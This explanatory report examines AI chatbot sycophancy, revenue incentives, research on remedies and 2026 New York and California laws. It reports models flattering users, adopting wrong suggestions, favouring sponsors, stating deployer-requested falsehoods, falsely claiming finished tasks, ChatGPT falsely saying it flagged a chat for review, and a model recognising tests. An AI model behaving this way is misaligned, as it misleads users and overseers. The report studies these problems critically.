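Anthropic already does something like the first of these, since it offers a free version of Claude and earns its money from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions. In early 2026 it promised in *Claude is a space to think* that users would not see sponsored links beside their conversations or product placements they hadn't asked for, and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers.

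Anthropic gives the example of someone who mentions that they have trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, surroundings and habits, while one with ads would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic thinks that even ads kept separate from the answers would do harm, because they would reward the company for getting people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, when the most useful conversation might be a short one.

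Anthropic's published constitution, which it uses to train Claude, is more explicit than OpenAI's promise about time spent and also covers return visits and dependence. It instructs Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Claude may be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we go back to because they do us good. Reliance is fine where the user would endorse it on reflection, as with someone who wants a working script and doesn't want to learn programming.

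One objection is that the promise costs Anthropic little, because most of its revenue comes from businesses and it has far fewer free users to support than OpenAI. Altman said that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole United States. The promise was also good advertising. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes the Super Bowl campaign Anthropic built on it, with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". Anthropic also left open the possibility of reversing the decision, saying that it will explain why if it has to revisit it.

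All of this is true, but a company is likely to keep a promise that suits it, and dropping this one after a national television campaign would be embarrassing. A better objection is that Anthropic claims too much. It says that when someone asks Claude to compare mortgage rates, Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". But subscribers renew when they feel well served, so Anthropic also has a reason to make Claude's answers pleasing. Its own researchers found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could mislead them. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid flattery and has put a rule against it in the constitution, but only tests of Claude can show whether the rule works.

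### Coding tools

Anthropic and its competitors also sell coding tools, and more use of these often does mean more revenue. Developers who connect to a model directly usually pay per token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. A coding agent reads files, writes code, runs tests and tries again, and the customer pays for the tokens in every attempt.

Suppose an engineer proposes a flawed design. An agent that objects at once and builds a sound version uses two million tokens. An agent that calls the plan excellent uses two million to build it and, a week later, three million more to replace it. A seller charging $10 per million tokens takes in $20 from the first agent's work and $50 from the second's.

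The engineer's employer loses much more than $30, since a day of rebuilding would use several hundred dollars of her time. The employer can also usually try a competitor's tool easily. This is the strongest version of the defenders' argument that selling products for work gives companies a reason to keep them honest. But it depends on someone connecting the wasted day with the agent's original enthusiasm for the plan. Tests catch code that fails, but they don't show that the assistant should have argued with the plan. The engineer may well remember the rebuilding as quick, given how wrong the developers in METR's study were about whether AI had sped them up.

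Often someone other than the user pays for the tool. An engineer asks for the tool she enjoys, and her manager sees a monthly bill and a chart of how much each team uses it. If the manager takes heavy use as proof of value, the manager will keep paying for a tool that makes engineers feel productive. Unlike a flat fee, though, a bill that rises with use also gives the manager a reason to ask what the company got for its money.

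A company that builds its coding tool on another firm's model can have the opposite incentive. If it charges a flat monthly price and pays its supplier by the token, every long session reduces its profit. It will want to use a cheaper model or have the tool stop after fewer attempts. Its customers risk getting code that the tool hasn't checked thoroughly, and the company would save the cost of another round of tests if the tool confidently reported that the code works.

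### Whether revenue shows in how models behave

Nobody appears to have measured whether a company's source of revenue affects how much its models flatter people. All 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favoured the user's leaning, whichever company made them. This fits both the critics' view that every company wants its users to come back and the view that similar training methods produce similar flattery.

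A study of sponsored recommendations comes closer to testing this. Wu and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Washington, asked 23 models to help with a choice between two flights, one of which was sponsored and cost nearly twice as much. They also mildly instructed the models to favour the sponsor, as a company selling ads might. The marketing firm Goodie reports that 18 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

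Claude's low figure is what Anthropic would hope for, but the model that came second to Claude in protecting the user is from Google, which earns more from advertising than any other company. The experiment measures how readily a model obeys an instruction that works against the user, not what its maker would instruct it to do. The effect may also be easy to undo. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which re-examined the experiment, reports that a user's prompt of about thirty tokens asking for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

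Having no ads doesn't guarantee neutral advice. Researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 models invented user profiles and asked for travel and shopping help. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor ones, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). No advertiser paid for these recommendations. They may reflect an assumption that rich people care more about comfort than price. That is often true, but it doesn't help someone who asked for the cheapest flight.

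OpenAI's introduction of ads allows a better test. Ads reached the United States in February 2026 and Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August, but only on the Free and Go plans. Researchers could submit the same weak essays and bad business plans from accounts with and without ads, before and after ads reached each country, and compare how much praise each account receives. If praise increased only in the accounts with ads, advertising would be the most likely cause. But if OpenAI trains one model for all its customers, any change would also affect the accounts without ads, and the comparison would not detect it.

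## Design changes that keep confidence in line with ability

Companies can change how they train their models, what they check before a launch and what users see, however they earn their money. Researchers have tried remedies at all three points. Several reduce flattery or overconfidence, but they can also make an assistant respond more slowly, sound colder or reject corrections.

### Rating advice after the outcome

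Users who rate a chat as it ends are partly predicting how well the advice will turn out. Someone who asks an assistant which television to buy rates the advice before the television arrives, so an assistant that exaggerates what the television can do gets a better rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed evaluators how the purchase turned out before asking them for a rating.

In the simulated shop, only the assistant can see the features of the three products. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the feature they need scores −1. For a suitable purchase, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and two 8K sets cost $800 and $1,000. Buying the $800 set scores 1, buying the $1,000 set scores 0.8, and buying a 4K set at any price scores −1.

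The researchers trained small Llama models as shop assistants, while a larger Llama model played the customers and rated the advice. When the larger model rated each chat immediately, satisfaction rose during training, but the customers' real score fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case the assistant told a customer that two TVs had 8K resolution when neither did. When the larger model saw the outcome before rating, both measures rose, and an online study with human participants also favoured this method. The assistant trained this way also did better on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, although its training covered only shopping.

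A model simulates the outcome, so nobody has to wait for a delivery. Errors in the simulation don't give the assistant a reason to lie, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. But the method suits advice whose outcome someone can specify, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. A simulation of how a marriage will fare after a blunt text message is mostly guesswork. It is also unclear how well results from small models and simulated customers carry over to a product like ChatGPT.

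Cost is another obstacle. *Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve users' well-being, points out that companies can collect ratings of single sessions cheaply but rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which would be hard to turn into frequent training signals.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction after it withdrew the GPT-4o update. The value of that promise depends on how the company measures satisfaction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that approximates "long-term user value" with rewards for deeper sessions, return visits and interest in new kinds of content. An AI company that used this definition would still be training for engagement and retention. It would be better to ask users a month later whether the advice had worked, although they still couldn't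 report mistakes they hadn't noticed.

Companies can also rely less on ratings. *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper on Meta's social chatbots, reports that predictions of thumbs-up ratings worked poorly as direct rewards. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a sensible clarifying question, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. After a failed experiment, Meta's team used the predictions only as additional scores for ranking several replies to the same prompt, which reduces the influence of ratings but doesn't remove it.

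### Training against sycophancy

Engineers can also train a model to resist a user's opinion. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that training Google's 8-billion-parameter PaLM model to follow instructions had made it repeat users' opinions 26% more often. Short extra training on artificial examples made such models repeat them up to 10% less often. It also stopped the larger models from agreeing when users endorsed sums that were plainly wrong.

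*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses pairs of prompts, such as "What is 2 + 2?" and the same question with a note that the user likes the answer 5. The researchers record the model's answer to the plain question and train it to answer the other prompt the same way. The recorded answers need to come from the current model, because an older model's answers would also teach it that model's weaknesses. This training works well for arithmetic, where the user's preference is irrelevant, but it would be a mistake to apply it when someone asks for feedback on a speech and mentions that the audience will be hostile, since that should change the answer.

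Telling a model not to flatter takes much less effort but is much less reliable. *SWAY* (2026) found that this instruction had little effect on most models and made some more sycophantic. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus responded best but still leaned towards the user's premise. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) similarly found that asking models to check the question or their answer improved truthfulness by only 1.6% to 3.6%, while its training method improved it by 31.9% to 46.4%.

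Evidence about released products comes mostly from the companies that make them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports on tests run before the June launch, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. In Anthropic's broadest comparison, one model held about 2,900 test sessions with each model being tested, and another scored the transcripts. Sonnet 5 also drifted much less from its usual character in long conversations, which could matter to users like Allan Brooks.

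Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often obeyed an instruction from the business deploying it to say something it knew was false. That differs from flattering a user, but praise for a weak essay might well count as low harm. But the model was also less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task, the kind of mistake that polished output can hide.

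### Models that stop listening

A model can become less sycophantic by giving less weight to suggestions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual questions with a suggested answer, which came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly without help, and half were right answers to questions it had answered incorrectly.

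| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Half of the suggestions were right, so these averages imply limits on how each model behaved. Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 56% of users' wrong answers, even if it accepted every right one. Opus 5 can have accepted at most 54% of the trustworthy corrections it needed. Opus 5 would look better in a test where users are always wrong, and Sonnet 5 in a test where the source is always right. Yet in Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5 performed best among the Claude models compared on one measure of sycophantic dishonesty.

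Similarly, telling models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to adopt the trustworthy source's answers. This decline was closely correlated with the decline in deference to the user (0.87 in the frontier models). When the researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy from open models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

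Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat whatever is in the prompt as evidence and give the user's word too much weight. Models followed users' false claims about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it. If they had been trying to please the user, they should have followed the claims less often when the user wouldn't see the answer. The questions were factual and multiple-choice, though, so the explanation may not extend to praise.

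Testing only one kind of error can make the worse assistant look better, as an invented example shows. Users challenge an assistant's answers 100 times and are right 60 times. A stubborn assistant changes its answer 20% of the time regardless of who is right, and a compliant one changes it 80% of the time. The stubborn assistant ends up with the right answer in 44 cases (12 where it gives way to a user who is right and 32 where it resists one who is wrong), and the compliant one in 56 (48 plus 8). On a test containing only users' mistakes, however, the stubborn assistant would score 80% and the compliant one 20%.

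*Room to Reconsider* (2026) notes that earlier studies of challenged answers mostly counted the correct answers that models abandoned. It also counted the wrong answers that models corrected, and found that the balance between the two depended on how much the model could write before answering. Models with room to reason could make good use of a challenge even when it contained no new information. Letting a model reconsider at length therefore seems better than training it to stand firm, although users wait longer and the company pays for more computing.

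Changes to an assistant's tone can also go too far and make it discouraging or cold. Anthropic tracks "wet blanket" replies, its term for those that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, and Sonnet 5 gave slightly more of them than Sonnet 4.6. Some staff who tried the model before its launch and some outside testers noticed a cooler, more reserved tone in personal conversations. Users also tend to rate a less agreeable assistant lower, so coldness has a commercial cost.

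A discouraging reply can be as inaccurate as a flattering one. The nurse in the earlier example already underestimated herself, and an assistant that dwelt on her gaps would make that worse. Users also learn no more about their work from an assistant that finds fault with everything than from one that praises everything, because neither response depends on the quality of the work.

### Tests that can stop a launch

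When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. On 2 May 2025 it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and explain known limitations when it announced updates.

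OpenAI says it now tests every new model for sycophancy, which was part of this promise. The promise that testers can overrule users' ratings is harder to check. There seems to be no public record of OpenAI holding back a model over its personality after a good A/B test, but a cancelled launch would normally stay secret. OpenAI could make this easier to check by publishing each model's sycophancy score, the score that would have blocked the launch, and whether any testers objected.

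Publishing results doesn't by itself stop a launch either. Anthropic's tests had found the regression in honesty, but the company still released the model to approved customers as Mythos 5.1 and to everyone as Fable 5.1.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's most realistic evaluation of misuse and misalignment, Sonnet 5 remarked in 6% of runs that it might be in a test, and its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. But a model that was more candid in tests than with users could pass a sycophancy test and still flatter people.

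### A launch decision with a limit on the confidence gap

Sycophancy tests measure a model's responses, so they can't show how capable its users feel. A company could measure the gap between users' confidence and their ability before it launches a model.

Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of an assistant. It has people answer 20 questions with each version and guess how many they got right. With version A, users guess 14 and get 13 right, while with version B they guess 17 and also get 13 right. In a separate A/B test, thirty-day retention is 40% for A and 42% for B. Since users do equally well with both, a manager who looks only at scores and retention will launch B. If a million people sign up each month, 20,000 more of them will still be using the product after thirty days with B than with A.

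Suppose the company has a rule that the average confidence gap may not exceed two marks. The gap is one mark for A and four for B, so the company launches A and gives up the 20,000 users. It could also ask its engineers why B's users overestimate their scores by so much. If the compliments cause the overestimate but people come back for the clearer layout, the company can keep the layout and remove the compliments.

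A strict limit on overestimation is safer than a penalty for it. If the company subtracted half a point of retention for each mark of overestimation, A would score 39.5 and B would score 40, so the company would still choose B. The same is true of any penalty under two-thirds of a point per mark. Even with a larger penalty, a big enough gain in retention could outweigh any amount of overconfidence.

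If individual gaps have a standard deviation of four marks, 400 users per version are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.4 marks. Distinguishing the two-point difference in retention from chance takes about 5,000 users per version. Finding suitable questions is harder, because they must have known answers and resemble what people ask the assistant. Such questions exist for tax forms, but there are few for advice about family quarrels.

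A company that wanted to launch B anyway could game the limit. It could choose easier questions, because someone who gets 19 out of 20 can't overestimate their score by more than one mark. It could show a warning about AI errors just before people guess their scores, then leave it out of the product. It could publish only the average overestimate, which would be two marks if half the users overestimated by eight and half underestimated by four. Or it could test people only while they have the assistant, and so miss larger overestimates like the one the student in the earlier example made when she worked alone.

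A worse product could satisfy the limit as well, as two further versions illustrate.

| Version | Average guess | Average score | Confidence gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 13 | +1 | 40% |
| B | 17 | 13 | +4 | 42% |
| C, which criticises everything | 10 | 13 | −3 | 38% |
| D, which helps less | 9 | 9 | 0 | 37% |

C's users do as well as A's but underestimate themselves, so the company needs a lower limit on the gap, such as −2, to exclude C. D's users judge themselves perfectly but do badly, so it also needs a minimum score to exclude D. The company should also check how much the gap varies between users, and someone who gains nothing from the launch should choose the questions.

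### Making users think first

Product designers can also add friction, a deliberate extra step that makes the user think or check before going on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where a hasty mistake can kill someone.

In the best-known trial with AI, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw each suggestion immediately with an explanation, and some of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others faced one of three kinds of friction: they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click to see it, or make their own choice first, which they could then revise.

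| Help | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong | "I would like to use this system frequently" (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 3.13 |
| Suggestion at once | 56% | 8% | 3.78 |
| Suggestion with friction | 57% | 27% | 3.62 |

Friction more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. But the overall score rose by only one point. The gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong would have raised it by nearly five, so people who met friction must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right. They seem to have become more doubtful of the AI in general, and only somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad.

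The abstract reports that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and later papers often repeat this. The average ratings support it only weakly. People found the versions with friction more complex, but they were only slightly less keen to use them, and that difference could be due to chance. The evidence for the claim is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, which would also happen if people who rely heavily on a tool tend to like it.

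Friction also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, they got the whole replacement right 11% of the time with friction and 2% without it. For the others, the rates were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be chance. An assistant that makes everyone stop and think may therefore give the least help to users who are least inclined to check its answers.

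Friction can also lead people to rely on the AI more. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's. Once that step was removed, they relied on the AI more, perhaps because they had found the step tiring. The researchers suggest adding it only when the AI isn't highly confident. This would annoy users less, but it requires a model whose confidence is a good guide to when it is likely to be wrong.

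### Explaining, hints and study modes

Daniela da Silva Fernandes, who led the law school test experiments, suggests that an assistant ask users to explain their reasoning. Aalto University reports that most participants sent the chatbot a single message per question and accepted the answer, so they had little chance to discover what they hadn't understood. Her experiments didn't test the suggestion, but a trial of study assistants tested a similar idea.

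Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four AI assistants. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other three each used self-explanation, quizzes with contrasting answers, or guided hints. Participants studied a concept and solved a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task they rated their understanding and answered a question that a researcher graded.

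After studying the concept, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, but averaged only 1.90 out of 3 on the graded question. Those who used self-explanation rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. When both measures are converted to percentages of their range, the gap between self-rating and score is 28 points for the ordinary chatbot group and 4 for the self-explanation group. This comparison is rough because a self-rating isn't a prediction of a score, and the difference in scores between the groups could be due to chance. On the puzzle, the group with guided hints scored about 45% higher than the ordinary chatbot group, the only improvement in scores that clearly survived correction for multiple comparisons.

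Participants did not clearly dislike the versions that helped them. The four groups reported similar workload, trust and enjoyment, though with about 21 people in each, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. It is unclear whether these versions took more time. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that the self-explanation group finished the first task faster than the ordinary group, but the statistics in their table seem to show the opposite.

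Optional help was less popular. The quiz group saw about 2.5 quizzes per task and answered only 0.8, and most people in the hints group never pressed the hint button, getting their hints through the conversation instead. This is a problem for study modes, which give hints and questions instead of answers, because students have to switch them on and can leave them off when a deadline is close.

Study modes may still help those who use them. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in an exam, and tutoring guardrails reduced that disadvantage. The paper also reports a similar experiment on mathematical proofs. Students who got early access to two support interfaces, one of them an AI chatbot, earned higher homework marks but did no better in an exam without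 AI.

Once all the students had access, those with less confidence in their ability used the interfaces more, and those who sent the chatbot more messages got lower marks in the next exam. The messages may not have caused the lower marks, because struggling students may have asked for more help. But it would be unwise to rely on the least confident students to choose the more demanding mode.

### Warnings, sources and chosen personalities

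Showing the AI's uncertainty is less intrusive than making users do something, but the evidence that it works is weaker. In Buçinca and colleagues' trial, people who saw a confidence figure did no better than those who saw only an explanation. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI's answer about research papers. The interface lowered people's trust in the AI, but they relied on its answers about as much as before and were just as confident in themselves. The researchers suggest that learning the new interface may have distracted people from the writing task.

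A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its overall score is about the same, but users get more confident-looking mistakes.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a display that tracks how a model's traits shift during a conversation. Going by the title, the display helped people judge the model's behaviour more accurately. Someone who sees that a chatbot has become steadily more agreeable has a reason to discount its latest compliment, but may not judge their own work more accurately as a result.

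Some statutes now require companion chatbots to show break reminders. These may help someone who has lost track of time, but they do not change the content of the conversation, so a pause would have done little to help Allan Brooks if he had returned to the same one. OpenAI does not appear to have published a trial of its reminders.

Letting users choose an assistant's personality suits their taste, but the people who most need criticism may not choose a critical one. A company can reduce this problem by having the setting change only the assistant's tone. It could test this by submitting the same flawed business plan under each personality and checking whether a friendly assistant mentions as many of the flaws as a blunt one.

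### Steven Adler's recommendations

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, studied Brooks's conversations and then wrote advice for AI companies. Most of it concerns delusions, the extreme case of feeling competent, but much of it would also help ordinary users.

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) first recommends that chatbots be honest about what they can do. When Brooks wanted to report his experience, ChatGPT told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. He recommends that companies give a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features, regularly test whether it describes them truthfully, and include this honesty in their written principles for its behaviour. These are among his cheapest suggestions to implement, and they have no downside for users.

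Adler also wants companies to staff their support teams properly. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI about severe psychological harm, the company replied with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. A later reply encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. Adler accepts that OpenAI gets an enormous number of messages and that many of its support staff aren't equipped to help people in crisis.

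Companies should also use the safety tools they already have. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had automated classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that nothing in its safety process acted on them. Connecting the classifiers to that process would be a technical job, and OpenAI would have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Setting the threshold high enough to avoid interrupting novelists and physicists with unusual ideas would mean missing people like Brooks.

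Adler's other suggestions would probably reduce engagement. He recommends nudging people to end long chats and start new ones, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. According to *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, he also wants chatbots to have a higher threshold for asking follow-up questions. Users who start a new chat have to explain their project again, but they could also get something closer to the second opinion that Brooks got from Gemini.

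OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since strengthened safeguards on sensitive topics, directed more people to professional help and encouraged breaks during long sessions. OpenAI didn't mention the classifiers in its statement.

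## What lawmakers, regulators and courts have done

Adler could only recommend that AI companies make changes. In September and October 2026, California and New York enacted laws that will require some changes, mostly for users under 18, and eight states asked their courts to order OpenAI to make others.

### New York's ban on flattering minors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18.

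| Subject | What the chatbot may not do |
|---|---|
| Its nature | Suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions; deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
| Its relationship with the user | Imply a personal or professional relationship or a position of authority; present opinions or emotional appeals as its own; use any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general bans by regulation |
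| Flattery | Flatter the user or behave sycophantically |
| Emotions and memory | Raise the user's emotions unprompted; use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago |
| Dangerous or sexual content | Promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; produce sexually explicit material |
| Engagement | Optimise for engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails |

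The ban on flattery applies whether or not the flattery harms anyone, but the clause on engagement applies only when the pursuit of engagement overrides a safeguard. A New York bill from 2025 would have gone further. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots "encouraging increased engagement", according to *AI companions risk over regulation with state legislation* (2025) by ITIF, a technology think tank. ITIF thought the bill repeated old fears about television and video games. Under the law that Hochul signed, a company may still train a chatbot to bring teenagers back every day if it avoids the other eleven features and leaves its safeguards intact.

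The law uses the word "companion" but covers any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear to fit that description. The law exempts systems that a business uses internally, customer service bots, and tools for research, efficiency or technical help. But customer service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant isn't exempt just because a student uses it for chemistry.

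Adults who skip the age check should also get the minors' version, which doesn't flatter users. A company may offer the banned features only to users whose age it has checked by an approved method. Until the state's rules on methods are in force, it can take a user's word that he is under 18 but not that he is an adult. It must also offer more than one way of checking age, including one that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous.

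The attorney general can sue for up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, refunds, the company's profits and the destruction of unlawfully collected data and algorithms trained on it. It's unclear from the text whether a violation is one reply, one conversation or one child. If each reply counts, the maximum penalty for sending one flattering reply to each of 1,000 teenagers is $25 million.

Vague terms matter more when penalties are that large. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, who said that several categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), relays some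 of the group's examples. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" may be encouraging him or illegally flattering him. The law covers features that produce a banned output "at any point" in an interaction, so a single reply might make a company liable. And if a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts, the rule on memory may stop the chatbot from using the earlier mention to warn her.

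The peanut example is the most damaging of these, because it follows from the plain words of the statute and a clearer definition of flattery wouldn't help. The uncertainty about flattery is a smaller problem. A prosecutor could probably show that calling a muddled essay brilliant is flattery, but would struggle with an assistant that put its criticism gently, a case on which the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey disagreed. The attorney general can also issue rules to clarify the terms.

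Business groups object mainly to the law's scope. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring tools, language-learning apps and coding assistants, which it thought did not pose the dangers of a companion chatbot. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, wanted the bill to protect only children under 13 and argued that it conflicted with a companion chatbot law that took effect in New York in November 2025. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, also raised free-speech concerns, according to Brinsa.

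Some of this is to be expected from companies facing a new rule, but tutoring is a difficult case. A good tutor tells a discouraged pupil when her third attempt is better than her first. That isn't flattery by any sensible definition, but a company's lawyers may still prefer an assistant that never praises anyone, which would most hurt pupils who underestimate themselves.

### California's audits and time limits

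California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. For users known to be minors, the text published in Sidley's *Cal SB243 companion chatbots* also requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

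SB 243 regulates the conditions around a conversation but very little of what the chatbot tells the user. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same year but promised to work on another. The result was SB 1119, which he signed on 10 September 2026 after the Senate gave it final approval by 39 to 0. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

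Most of the statute's duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator that lets children use its chatbot to take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing fourteen things. These include giving "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, claiming a special understanding of the child, and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

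California's wording on flattery is better than New York's because applying "disproportionate to the context" means comparing the praise with the work. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier text of the California bill defined "sycophantic" partly by the purpose behind the validation. Purpose would have been much harder to prove, since engineers who train a model on ratings may never intend it to flatter. But California's final wording covers only praise, so an assistant that agrees with a child's mistaken belief without complimenting her doesn't obviously break it. New York's ban covers sycophancy as well as flattery.

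Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot must also keep push notifications off, end a continuous session after one hour, and stop for the day after two hours. It must not carry memories from one conversation into another, though the law allows this for users aged 16 and over if the company has effective safeguards. OpenAI says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, so the daily limit is at least eight times that. It will affect only unusually heavy users, and it does not address flattery during shorter use.

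Before launching a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and document what it has done to reduce them. TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026) reports that Newsom's office called these assessments annual, but the statute ties them to launches and substantial changes. The statute's timing is more useful here because OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o arrived in an update. The assessment must cover foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. A company could find that its chatbot makes children overestimate their maths scores by four marks out of twenty without finding any of these harms.

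By 2029 an independent auditor must check whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and must do so again every two years. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably excludes most specialist companion apps, including some with the strongest incentive to prolong conversations. The public gets only a high-level summary of the audit report. The state attorney general gets a fuller summary and can request the report itself, which stays confidential.

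Public prosecutors in California can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. For 1,000 children, that is at most $5 million or $15 million, less than New York's maximum in the earlier example. Prosecutors would first have to show that the company's precautions were unreasonable. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

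The law also bars companies from using personal information from a child's chats to target ads at the child, though they may match ads to an interest in a product that the child expresses during the session.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special protections for minors, including the three-hour reminder. The bill sets no delayed start date for the deletion, so it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement protections don't begin until July. Unless another provision fills the gap, Californian children will have fewer legal protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026.

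### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

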